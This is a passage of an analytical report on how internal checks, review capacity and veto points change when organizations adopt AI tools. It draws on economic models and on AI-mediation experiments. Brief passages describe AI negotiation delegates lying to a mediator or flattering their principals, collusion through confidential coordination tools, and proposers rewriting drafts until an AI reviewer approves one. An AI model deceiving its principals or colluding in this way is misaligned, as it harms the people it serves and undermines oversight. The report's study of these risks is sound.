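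Another route is to settle many disputes together. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that when the same parties face many similar decisions, a rule limiting how often each can call a decision vital removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. An AI mediator that kept track of forty disputes a year could run such a rule more easily than a busy manager. Theorists are still extending the basic case to several items at once. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) does this for two assets.

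### Forethought's proposals

In February 2026, Forethought, a research organization concerned with the transition to advanced AI, published *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series of ideas for AI tools. The part on cooperation, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes several tools relevant to disputes like the one between sales and support. The tools are designs, and Forethought offers no measurements of how much time they would save.

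Fast facilitation is meant for groups of 3 to 300 people, who need not be online at the same time. An AI system reads the background documents and talks briefly and privately with each participant. It then maps the considerations and disagreements, does further research if needed, and works out whose input is most likely to change its understanding. It circulates a summary for correction and proposes a statement or a next step. People approve the proposal or complain, and the system revises it, with more rounds for more important decisions. Forethought considers this fairly feasible with present technology and points to the Habermas Machine, a 2024 experiment in AI mediation. In the database example, the tool could find the trade between start date and training costs, but it would help little if one head were waiting for the other to give in.

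Automated negotiation gives each side its own AI delegate. The delegate reads the relevant documents, questions the person it represents about unclear preferences, and chooses a strategy. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral mediator, which looks for deals both sides would like. The mediator can receive private information from each side without passing it on. A delegate checks with the person it represents when something important comes up and it isn't confident what they would want.

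Forethought accepts that, because of impossibility theorems, lying to the mediator will sometimes help the liar. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, helps little, or helps only in situations that are hard to recognise. That is a sensible aim, but a skilled delegate could recognise those situations. Forethought also says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today, and that nobody has solved the problem of delegates that please their principals instead of serving their interests. It suggests starting with small matters such as the office thermostat.

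AI arbitration would come in after a deal breaks down:

1. The system reads the contract, and both parties confirm its interpretation before they sign.
2. When a dispute arises, it collects documents, logs and messages, and offers each side an interview.
3. It considers the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent and each party's own, and simulates a debate between them where they differ.
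4. It gives a judgement with its reasons and can carry out the remedy automatically, for instance by releasing money held in escrow.
5. A party who disagrees can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or more for human auditors, and can ultimately go to court.

AI arbitration would shorten a war of attrition if the departments had agreed to it beforehand, because a quick ruling leaves little to gain from holding out. Forethought suggests trying it on an organization's internal disputes, or running it alongside ordinary arbitration without letting it decide. Forethought doubts that current systems have good enough judgement for high stakes, and says they cannot yet weigh conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the real world.

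Confidential monitoring checks whether promises are kept. If support pays more now because sales promises to maintain the database for three years, support needs to know that sales is keeping its word. Under Forethought's design, the two sides jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor examines all of one side's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It reports its conclusions, how complete its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Both sides receive the report, then the auditor's operator deletes the data. Of the four tools, this one goes furthest towards replacing a party's word with evidence, which was the purpose of the ten-week wait. Forethought thinks the tool is technically difficult to build because the most useful versions may need very high reliability.

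### The wider case, and collusion

The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours argues for these tools on a much larger scale. According to its article *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, advanced AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, forcing people to make decisions in months that once took years. AI might help them keep up by simulating thousands of hours of negotiation before proposing a deal, or by checking impartially that everyone is complying with one. The article cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders often choose war over a less damaging settlement because they cannot share information or make reliable commitments. Two departments face the same problems when losses are hidden and promises can't be enforced.

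Companies may build AI coordination tools anyway, but 80,000 Hours argues that getting them a few months earlier could matter and that the market neglects some uses. The work might also speed up dangerous AI, though 80,000 Hours expects that effect to be tiny compared with the billions already going into the field. People might use the tools to do harm, but it guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. It recommends that a few hundred people work on this for now and admits that some of the work could have negative effects. Its case is an argument about likely benefits, with no data on whether organizations decide faster.

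Collusion is the more troubling objection for internal checks. Forethought warns that coordination tools, especially confidential ones, could help with price-fixing, crime rings and even coup plots, and that AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society. It expects some versions to do more good than harm, since society could also use them to coordinate against these abuses, but it calls the balance an open question. 80,000 Hours quotes a related point from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that a world where everyone cooperates may be best even though some steps towards it make things worse.

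An internal check can fail if the people involved cooperate too well. Suppose sales wants the new database to store customers' card numbers, and the security team wants support for a larger budget. An AI mediator that searches for packages both sides accept could find one in which security drops its objection and sales backs the budget. The deal would benefit both departments but put customers at risk. Managers have always traded such favours, but a tool that compares thousands of packages would find more of them. Forethought sees little potential for misuse in transparent facilitation. But secrecy would persuade departments to reveal their real losses, so a company would have to choose which matters to keep confidential and which to open to an auditor.

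### How many consents to require

If AI makes agreement easier to reach, an organization could use the gain to decide faster or to require more people's consent. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, offers a way to choose how many members of a group must agree before it acts. Requiring few consents exposes people to harm from decisions that others impose on them. Requiring many makes decisions harder to reach, because it takes time to win people over and, near unanimity, each person can hold out for a better deal. The best number minimizes the sum of the harm from imposed decisions and the burden of reaching agreement.

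Suppose a company requires k consents for a certain kind of decision. In this invented example, each consent costs $4,000 to obtain and the expected harm to those not consulted is $36,000/k, so the total per decision, in thousands of dollars, is 4k + 36/k. If AI tools cut the cost of obtaining a consent to $1,000, the total becomes k + 36/k.

| Consents required (k) | Harm from imposed decisions | Total cost before AI | Total cost with AI |
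|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 40 | 37 |
| 2 | 18 | 26 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 | 25 | 13 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 27.2 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| 7 | 5.1 | 33.1 | 12.1 |

The best number of consents rises from three to six. Easier agreement would therefore justify more veto points, although people usually expect a tool that speeds up decisions to reduce them. Most of the benefit comes without adding any, though. A company that keeps its three consents cuts its cost from 24 to 15, and moving to six lowers it only to 12.

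The result depends on how much of the cost AI can cut. AI may nearly eliminate the work of searching for a compromise but not the delay from holding out, which Buchanan and Tullock expected to be worst when every consent is essential, as it is with veto points. If AI brought the cost of a consent down only to 2, the best number of consents would be four. The formula also assumes that each added consent protects somebody the others would have overlooked, so six reviewers who share a blind spot would not reduce the harm to 6.

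The extra veto points are worth having only if each one still works. If a company requires six consents but only three of the people giving them would stop a bad proposal, the harm stays at 12 and the total is 18, which is higher than it would be with three working checks alone. If only two would, the total is 24, the same as before the company had any AI.

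## How a check can survive on paper and stop working

A veto point can stop working while it stays on the organization chart. A head of security may keep her title and signature box for years after she last had the time, facts or skill to refuse anything, and AI tools can affect all three.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but usually have little control over it. Similarly, top executives often sign whatever their divisions propose. Real authority tends to go to whoever holds the information.

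In their model, a superior and her subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone studies them. The subordinate studies them and, if he succeeds, recommends the one that suits him best. The superior can study them too. If she learns the facts, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she accepts his recommendation, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. Her gain from learning the facts is

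(1 − αe)B,

where B is the value to her of the best project, e is the chance that the subordinate has a recommendation to make, and α is the share of B that his favourite brings her on average.

Suppose a company lawyer must approve a contract that a buyer proposes. The best contract on the market would be worth $100,000 to the company. The buyer's favourite is worth 80% as much on average, and he manages to prepare it 60% of the time. If the lawyer signs without studying the market, the company gains $48,000 on average, so knowing the facts is worth another $52,000. An AI assistant then raises the buyer's success rate to 95%. Signing without studying the market now brings $76,000, and knowing the facts adds only $24,000. The company gains less than half as much from the lawyer's study of the market, although the buyer is no better at choosing suppliers. It is sensible for her to study less,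 and the buyer gets his way more often.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm does best to overload the superior to some degree, because subordinates work harder when they know she is unlikely to overrule them, so an unread approval isn't always a failure. They also distinguish rubber-stamping from a deliberate policy of leaving small matters alone and intervening in large ones. This defence of unread approvals applies much better to office software than to a safety review, where the harm from one bad approval can exceed the benefit of years of extra initiative.

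### Who controls the summary

Suppose the head of security used to read a supplier's 60-page file and now reads a one-page AI summary of it. She has the same right to refuse the supplier, but she can use it only on grounds she knows about, so part of her real authority has passed to the people who decide what the summary contains. They include the colleague who chose the tool, the one who wrote its instructions, the department that pays for it and the company that developed it. If procurement pays and judges the tool by the days it saves, its staff will tend to prefer settings that produce fewer concerns, even if they are honest. A supplier who knows which tool the company uses can also word its file to get a more favorable summary.

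Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which a superior can verify without effort once she has it, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. If a summary reads "the supplier encrypts customer data" and links to the page of the audit report, she can check the claim in a minute. Without the link, she has to take it on trust. Links don't help her find omissions, because nothing on the page points to what is missing. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that must review large amounts of AI output, Naito (2026) notes that a summary containing only true statements can still reverse the meaning of its source. He cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

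The proposer also affects what goes into the tool. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can give his superior background information that makes her own investigation easier. He gains from this only if the share of his benefit he keeps when she chooses is larger than his chance of having a recommendation of his own. A buyer who keeps 80% of his benefit when the lawyer chooses will help her if his own success rate is 60%, but at 95% he does better by withholding the information. So an assistant that raises the buyer's success rate makes the lawyer less inclined to investigate and also makes the buyer less inclined to help her do it.

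The veto holder can keep more control if her own department buys and configures the tool, if the tool summarizes the supplier's full file rather than the proposer's extract, and if she reads some complete files herself to check their summaries. Each of these steps uses up some of the time the summary saved.

### Volume beyond capacity

Naito describes review capacity with a simple inequality. If V items arrive in a period, each needs L hours of proper review, and reviewers have C hours, then real review of everything is possible only if

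V × L ≤ C.

The earlier queue arithmetic showed how long items wait near this limit. Naito describes institutions that still meet their deadlines beyond it. Their reviewers keep approving items and reporting their usual output, so the institution seems to work when seen from outside. But they approve some items in batches with little examination, and judge others by signs such as the applicant's reputation or affiliation. He calls such review nominal, which is close to what this report means by a formality.

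The institution's own statistics may not show the change. Suppose 100 items arrive, 10 contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, finding 8 and missing 2. Then the numbers of items and errors double, each item gets half the time, and reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, finding 8 and missing 12. The count of errors found stays at 8, while six times as many get through.

The best evidence that time pressure weakens review comes from patents. Naito cites Frakes and Wasserman, who found in 2017 that when a promotion cut the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior facing an urgent decision likewise investigates briefly and is more likely to accept the subordinate's proposal.

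The effect of overload also depends on the default. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, point out that, leaving aside coordination costs, requiring every reviewer's approval selects the same projects as letting a project go ahead unless a reviewer vetoes it. This assumes that every reviewer looks at every project. When reviewers run out of time, projects that need approval are delayed, while projects that go ahead by default get through unread. A company that speeds up its checks by switching to "approved unless you object within five days" may therefore let projects through unread in its busiest weeks, when it would previously have delayed them.

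Naito expects overload to persist wherever volume grows by a percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount. With volume growing at 30% a year, doubling reviewing capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. He proposes capping reviewers' hours, limiting how many items each person may submit, and attaching a cost to unusually long or complicated submissions, which software can identify by counting pages or claims. In simulations, these measures postponed the overload by a median of three years, but he chose the parameter ranges himself and describes the central inequality as uncalibrated.

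His argument is about institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices and journals, and it applies less strongly inside a firm. A firm knows who its proposers are and can limit them. But the managers who would impose the limit have less reason to, because they usually want the proposals.

### Reliance on advice that is usually right

A check can also stop working because the tool is accurate. If an AI reviewer is right 99 times in 100, a person who rechecks every file finds almost no errors, and her attention drops. Naito cites experiments in which people searching for rare items miss a disproportionate share of them, and many studies of complacency among operators of automated systems. Adding explanations to the automated advice has often failed to help. A later section covers trials that measure how much reviewers with AI assistance catch.

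Pay can't easily make up for this. Suppose that reading a file properly takes effort a reviewer values at $50, and catches an error 80% of the time if there is one. When 10% of files contain an error, a reward of $625 per error found makes reading worthwhile. When 1% do, the reward has to be $6,250. Bastani and Cachon, whom Naito cites, also find in a formal analysis that the better the AI system, the more it costs to keep its supervisor vigilant. A company that cut its reviewers' pay because the tool now does most of the work would be moving in the wrong direction.

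An organization can end up worse off despite more accurate checks if volume also rises. In Naito's example, AI tools triple the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

In the US state of Georgia, a lawyer's filing cited court cases that didn't exist, and the trial judge relied on them in an order. The mistake came to light only when an appeals court vacated the order in 2025. The lawyer and the judge each had a duty to check the citations, and looking up a case takes minutes. Naito lists the episode among failures by people fully qualified to judge the content.

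### Reviewers who share their mistakes

Companies with several veto points count on one reviewer catching what another missed. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula for reviewers who must all approve. If each passes a bad project with probability p, and their errors are independent, n reviewers all pass it with probability pⁿ. Three reviewers who each pass 20% of bad proposals let through

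0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

Now let the three departments buy the same AI assistant, which also passes 20% of bad proposals. Half the time the reviewers think for themselves, and half the time all three follow the assistant's verdict. The share of bad proposals that gets through is then

0.5 × 0.8% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.4%,

which is 13 times as high, although the assistant is exactly as good as each human reviewer. Much less sharing does harm too. If the three follow the shared verdict only one time in ten, 2.7% get through, more than three times the original figure.

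A better assistant reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. The table also shows what happens to good proposals if each reviewer, human or AI, approves 90% of them.

| How the three approvals come about | Bad proposals let through | Good proposals let through |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | 0.8% | 73% |
| Shared verdict with 20% error, half the time | 10.4% | 81% |
| Shared verdict with 20% error, always | 20% | 90% |
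| Shared verdict with 5% error, half the time | 2.9% | 81% |
| Shared verdict with 5% error, always | 5% | 90% |

An assistant that passes 5% of bad proposals, a quarter of a human reviewer's rate, still lets through six times as many as three independent people, who together pass only 0.8%. But it wrongly blocks far fewer good ones. If one proposal in ten is bad, the assistant's single verdict is better unless a bad approval costs more than about 37 times what a good one earns. That is rare for office software, so a company could sensibly drop two of its three approvals there. The harm comes when a company believes it has three checks but has only one. For a decision that could ruin the company, three independent reviewers are worth the delay.

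A second reviewer who approves everything can do more harm than having no second reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz show that reviewers in series rationally set a lower bar than reviewers whose decision is final, because each knows that someone else will look. Suppose a lone reviewer would let through 20% of bad proposals, while two reviewers in series would each let through 30%, or 9% together. If the second starts signing automatically and the first doesn't know, 30% get through, compared with 20% for one reviewer who knew she was alone.

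These models also give a reason to be hopeful about AI. Sah and Stiglitz write that if evaluation cost nothing, an organization could easily make perfect decisions by asking as many reviewers as it liked. A majority vote of eleven independent reviewers, each right 80% of the time, would be wrong on only 1.2% of proposals. AI reviews cost very little, so a company could buy eleven. But eleven copies of one model that always agree would be wrong 20% of the time, so the benefit of cheap review depends on how different the reviewers are.

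### How alike language models are when they are wrong

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models make the same mistakes, mostly with exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of test results and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong. Models with shared characteristics agreed more, but one pair from two different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly known connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. If that pattern holds, replacing two mediocre assistants with two excellent ones reduces the errors of each but makes the second opinion less useful than it seems.

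Buying models from two suppliers therefore helps only in part. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong. Each model was highly confident in the mistakes they shared, so a reviewer who trusted confident agreement would have accepted them. The sample is small, and for at least one pair of models the excess of identical wrong answers could have been due to chance.

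*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 practical calculation problems and correlated their answer patterns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least like the others, but its correlation with most of them was still between about 0.38 and 0.54. If two reviewers each passed 20% of bad proposals and their errors had a correlation in that range, both would pass 10% to 13% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. A second copy of the first model would leave the figure at 20%, so a second model from another supplier does help, but less than an independent reviewer would.

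*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026) uses a stricter count. Of the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it measures the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. For approvals, it hardly matters whether the wrong answers match in detail, because a reviewer can only pass or refuse, and two reviewers who pass a bad contract for different reasons have made the same mistake. A company needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong together on its own kind of file, and it can't learn that from exam questions. Even the 0.8% is optimistic, because human colleagues aren't fully independent either.

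An AI reviewer that does well on a fixed set of test proposals can still fail when proposers adapt to it. If a proposer can run the company's AI reviewer on his own drafts, he can keep rewriting until one passes. Suppose the reviewer passes a bad proposal 5% of the time and each rewrite has an independent chance. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one version has passed. Testing drafts in advance also saves honest proposers a lot of rework. A company can keep that benefit and limit abuse by logging the drafts and showing them to the human reviewer.

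### Thresholds, skill and staff

There is less evidence on three slower changes. The first concerns the limits below which software may approve alone. Suppose a company lets software approve contracts under $25,000 and raises the limit by 10% every quarter because nothing has gone wrong. After three years the limit is about $78,000, though nobody decided to triple it. That record is weak evidence that the higher limit is safe, because a bad contract may do no visible harm until renewal, and fewer people are now reading contracts. The Bartolucci and Vivo model discussed earlier shows that loosening a check can also be a rational response to a longer queue. Naito describes the same problem in scoring submissions. If software compares each submission with the recent average, and the average grows longer, it gradually stops flagging long ones. He would use the average from a set period instead,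 and change it only by a published decision, with a limit on the size of each change. Changes to an approval limit could follow the same rules.

A check can also weaken because reviewers lose skill. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in a 1983 paper on automation, which Naito cites, that automating a task leaves people to monitor a system that usually works and to step in when it fails in unfamiliar ways, a job that suits them badly. In contract review, junior lawyers learn what a normal contract looks like from routine files. If software clears those files, senior lawyers may keep their skills by working on the difficult ones that still reach them, but the company trains few successors. The company would notice the loss only after some years, when it would be expensive to repair. It could have each reviewer do a share of routine files unaided and compare the results with the software's.

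Finally, some checks exist only because people do the work. A payment to a fictitious supplier needs somebody to enter it, somebody to match the invoice and somebody to release the money, and any of them can refuse or ask an awkward question. If ten employees each have an independent 10% chance of refusing to take part in something improper, the chance that at least one refuses is 65%, though no rule book lists this as a veto point. When software does the ten jobs, the chance of a refusal depends on how its owners configured it, and the person giving the improper order may be one of those owners. Staff sometimes refuse legitimate work too, and a well-designed system could refuse improper orders more reliably than a frightened clerk. But a company that automates these jobs should decide explicitly who may change what the system refuses, because employees used to decide for themselves what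 to refuse.

Replacing people can weaken a check even without software. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment and training as ways for a superior to bring her subordinates' interests closer to her own, and an executive can do the same with reviewers. A new head of security who agrees with the head of sales on most things will rarely refuse him. This resembles Tsebelis's finding that a veto player whose preferences are close to the others' adds little constraint.

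### The case against keeping AI out

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that checks at scientific journals and conferences are safer with AI than without it. It defines verification pressure as the number of incoming claims times the work of checking each one, divided by the checking capacity. If a conference's submissions need 20,000 hours of proper checking and its reviewers have 10,000, the pressure is 2, so they can verify half, and they judge the rest by appearances. If AI writing tools double the submissions, reviewers can verify only a quarter, even if none of them uses AI.

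The paper then derives how closely scores track true quality. If the noise in papers' appearance is as large as the real differences in their quality, the correlation between score and quality is 0.89 when reviewers verify half the papers and 0.80 when they verify a quarter. This formula averages verified and unverified judgements within each score. The authors, however, describe reviewers fully verifying some papers and not verifying others, which gives correlations of 0.82 and 0.76, so the formula is somewhat optimistic.

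Authors in the model also divide their effort between sound work and looking good, and as verification becomes rarer, looking good becomes more rewarding. Past a threshold, they put no effort into sound work. A journal's scores may still look healthy at that point, so a good reputation is a poor guide to whether its review will keep working.

You et al. call staying away from AI "a strategy for certain defeat", which is too strong because it assumes that human capacity stays fixed and that the institution keeps accepting everything. Naito would instead limit the intake and leave the reviewing to people. You et al. dislike entry barriers, which can protect established researchers and discourage risky ideas. Naito objects that an AI check must itself be checked when a person is accountable for the result. But an organization can learn how reliable the tool is by rechecking a random sample of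 its verdicts, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the volume.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Naito's argument excludes fields where software can establish correctness mechanically, which is the kind of work You and colleagues want AI to do: rerunning an experiment with different random settings, testing whether the submitted code does what the paper describes, and linking each claim to its evidence. They oppose tools that learn to predict human reviewers' scores, because these produce more verdicts without more checking and so hide the problem. They cite an experiment in which automatically written reviews changed little when faulty reasoning was planted in the papers.

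The same distinction applies inside a company. One tool might list every clause in a contract that departs from the standard terms, with page numbers, which lets a lawyer examine more contracts in a day. Another might give the contract a risk score based on past approvals, which repeats what overworked lawyers did in earlier years. Many of reviewers' decisions, such as whether a supplier is trustworthy, fall between these two cases, and neither paper has data on how many.

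### Telling a working check from a formality

The most direct way to test whether a check still works is to plant errors. Someone outside the review team puts a contract with a forbidden clause, or a summary with a false statement, into the normal flow and sees whether the reviewers catch it. Naito recommends such audits to detect when reviewers start to miss more errors. The tester must be able to withdraw the item before it takes effect, the reviewers must not be able to recognise it as a test, and the errors should be as subtle as real ones.

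A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The test should also cover the whole chain of approvals, because testing reviewers separately can't reveal shared mistakes. In the example of the assistant with a 20% error rate, each of the three reviewers catches 80% of bad proposals, whether they think for themselves or follow the assistant. If the company sends 50 planted errors through all three, it should expect none or one to get through when the reviewers are independent, and about five when they follow a shared verdict half the time. Measuring rare failures takes many more trials. Even 300 planted errors without a miss would show only that the miss rate is probably below 1%.

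Defects that surface after approval show what reviewers missed, but they show it late. The useful figure is the share of all known errors that reviewers caught, which in the earlier example falls from 80% to 40% while the number caught stays at 8. Some errors surface only after years or not at all, so a company that waits for complaints will overestimate the share its reviewers catch. You et al. propose thorough audits of a random sample of accepted papers. Auditing approved contracts in the same way finds errors sooner and gives a fair estimate of the errors in the contracts that nobody audited.

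Time per item is easy to record, but it is mainly useful for spotting reviews that were too quick. A reviewer who approves a 60-page file after 90 seconds hasn't read it, but a 40-minute review is weak evidence of care, since the file may have been open during lunch. A falling average can also be a good sign if software has taken over the tedious part, so time per item is most useful alongside the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

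The share of approvals that come with comments has a similar weakness, because once managers watch this figure, reviewers can have an AI assistant write the comments. Counting comments that led to a change in the proposal is harder to fake, and is close to the measure that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest. Some silent approvals (human approvals without any comment) follow careful reading of a faultless proposal, but if a reviewer's last 300 approvals were all silent, somebody should look into it. A later section reports how common silent approvals are at software companies that have measured them.

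The number of vetoes is a poor measure of whether a check still works. A reviewer who has refused 2 proposals out of 500 may be approving them automatically, or she may be so good at catching bad proposals that people rarely submit them. Aghion and Tirole noticed this problem when they considered counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. The count needs a correction for self-censorship, because people who expect a refusal don't ask.

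A reviewer's veto count can be a misleading measure of how well she stops bad proposals. In a simple example, a proposer gains 10 if a bad proposal gets through and loses 5, in wasted work and reputation, if the reviewer refuses it. Submitting one is worthwhile on average only if the reviewer catches fewer than two-thirds of bad proposals. At a catch rate of 70%, nobody submits one, so there are no vetoes and no bad approvals. If the rate falls to 60%, all 50 people with a bad idea submit it, and the reviewer refuses 30 and passes 20. She looks much more active, but she has become slightly worse at catching bad proposals and no longer deters them. If the rate falls to 4%, she refuses 2 and passes 48, and the veto count is back near zero.

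Random audits can restore the deterrent even if the reviewer doesn't improve. If the reviewer catches 60% of bad proposals, the other 40% are approved. If the company then audits a quarter of approvals, always finds the error, and makes the proposer bear the same loss as after a refusal, only 30% of bad proposals succeed. The proposer expects to gain 3 and lose 3.5, so he doesn't submit the proposal.

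A company that can't run such tests can still look at what happens before submission. Aghion and Tirole suggest finding out whom people court, because people court those with real authority. If product managers ask the security team for advice before they design anything, and drop ideas after those conversations, the team's veto works even though it never appears in the records. If they first hear from security when the automatic approval arrives, the veto probably doesn't work.

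## Experiments on AI-mediated agreement

Researchers have tested AI mediation mainly on volunteers who discuss public policy with strangers online. These trials are a fairly good test of whether software can write a statement that people with different views will endorse. A mediator between sales and security teams must also get the consent of people who can refuse and may gain by refusing, and almost none of the trials included such people.

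### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in the journal Science in 2024, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed communication as the way to mutual understanding. It takes a small group through one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

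1. Each member writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model, trained on how earlier participants ranked statements, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, given that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading candidates. If one statement would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, this method chooses it.
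5. The members rank the leading candidates themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winner, and the system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly the effect of 4 people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split question. Both effects are modest. According to Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, people often found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more impartial. A statement with these qualities can still propose a bad decision.

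*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reviews these results and discusses what they mean for public decisions. The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. The round of critiques also helped, even after allowing for the extra effort participants had put in by then. The team replicated the findings with a representative sample of the British population.

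After participants gave their opinions, the machine weighted the majority and the minority in proportion to their size. After they wrote critiques, it gave the minority more than its proportional share. That may be welcome in a citizens' assembly, but a department that knew this would have a reason to write harsher critiques.

One round on one question took about 15 minutes with the machine, which drafted in seconds what took human mediators several minutes. If a human needed five minutes for each of the two drafts, the round would take each member about ten minutes longer. That difference is small if three department heads need a week to find a free hour together. The format might save more time because people can write opinions and critiques at different times. But the experiments timed the mediator and did not measure how long busy managers would take to respond between other tasks.

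### Votes and vetoes

The voting rule in step 4 is designed for groups in which no single member can block the result. Suppose sales, finance and security must all approve a new payment feature, and rank three options like this:

| Option | Sales | Finance | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, audit later | 1st | 1st | 3rd |
| Audit first, launch in a month | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| No launch | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |

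The Schulze method picks "launch now" because it beats each of the other drafts by two votes to one. But security has a veto and prefers no launch to launching now. "Audit first" is the only draft that all three voters prefer to no launch. A mediator working with veto holders should therefore discard every draft that any of them likes less than no deal, then apply the Schulze method to the rest.

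The Habermas Machine could work this way, since Tessler and colleagues say that designers can change its voting rule. One rule tried in a predecessor system counts only the most dissatisfied member, and it would choose "audit first" in this example. That rule compares how strongly people feel, so members can gain by overstating their dislike. The team chose rankings partly to avoid this. But a veto holder can also exaggerate in a ranking, by placing an acceptable deal below no deal, so the limits that conflicting interests set on any mediator still apply.

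Tessler and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different problem, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A democratic process can have wide participation, careful deliberation or an equal say for everyone, but it is hard to have all three. A referendum gives many people an equal vote without much deliberation, while a citizens' assembly deliberates well but seats few people. AI mediation might ease this conflict because software can read thousands of opinions. To show how long deliberation can take now, the team cites the American rule for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates helped to redesign it over 20 years, and many of them praised the result.

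The 2026 paper also describes an obstacle to equality. A model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, and the election would then misrepresent them. Inside a company, the same could happen to a reviewer who writes terse notes in her second language. Designers can make the voting rule account for uncertain predictions, but according to the paper this wouldn't fully remove the bias.

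Departments face a milder version of the trilemma because a launch has perhaps three veto holders instead of millions. Their main constraint is the quality of discussion, which later trials have measured more directly.

### Better discussions and the same decisions

Internal checks often work by pooling facts. The lawyer knows about the contract, the security engineer knows about the supplier's last breach, and the right decision may depend on both. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI facilitator helps groups pool facts. The study put 1,475 people into 281 groups, each with five decision makers who had to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. All the facts together favoured Eldoron, which scored 6 points against 2 for Myloria, but each decision maker saw only some of the facts, and those made Myloria look best.

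Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a message asking everyone to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, mostly to draw out particular members. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 possible facts than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no facilitator.

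The decisions didn't improve. Eldoron, the correct choice, won in 23% of the groups with the AI facilitator and 31% of those with no facilitator. The difference could easily be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 6. The groups had often uncovered enough to decide correctly, and 63% of the AI-facilitated groups would have chosen Eldoron if they had added up the good and bad points they mentioned. Instead, they kept preferring the city that had looked best at the start.

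The facilitator was instructed to run the discussion and keep score, not to recommend a city. A newer model that added up the points and showed the group which city led might well have changed the result. But it would also have come close to making the decision itself, and the group's approval would have been only as reliable as the model's arithmetic.

All groups had to talk for the full ten minutes, so the trial could not detect any time savings. It measured the quality of the decision, which few others did. Most groups chose the wrong city, but participants rated their groups as productive and well structured whether or not they had a facilitator. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a group has caught a mistake.

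Preparing people separately may work better than steering them as a group. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested separate preparation in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before a group discussion of a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, one set of participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might reason. A second set answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third watched an unrelated video.

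The researchers used an AI model to score how well participants gave reasons, respected counterarguments and sought compromise. They checked the model's scoring against human judgement on a sample of 108 messages. About 62% of the groups prepared by the chatbot scored above the median group that had watched the video. Written reflection without the chatbot made no detectable difference. Only groups whose members disagreed on the question benefited from the chatbot.

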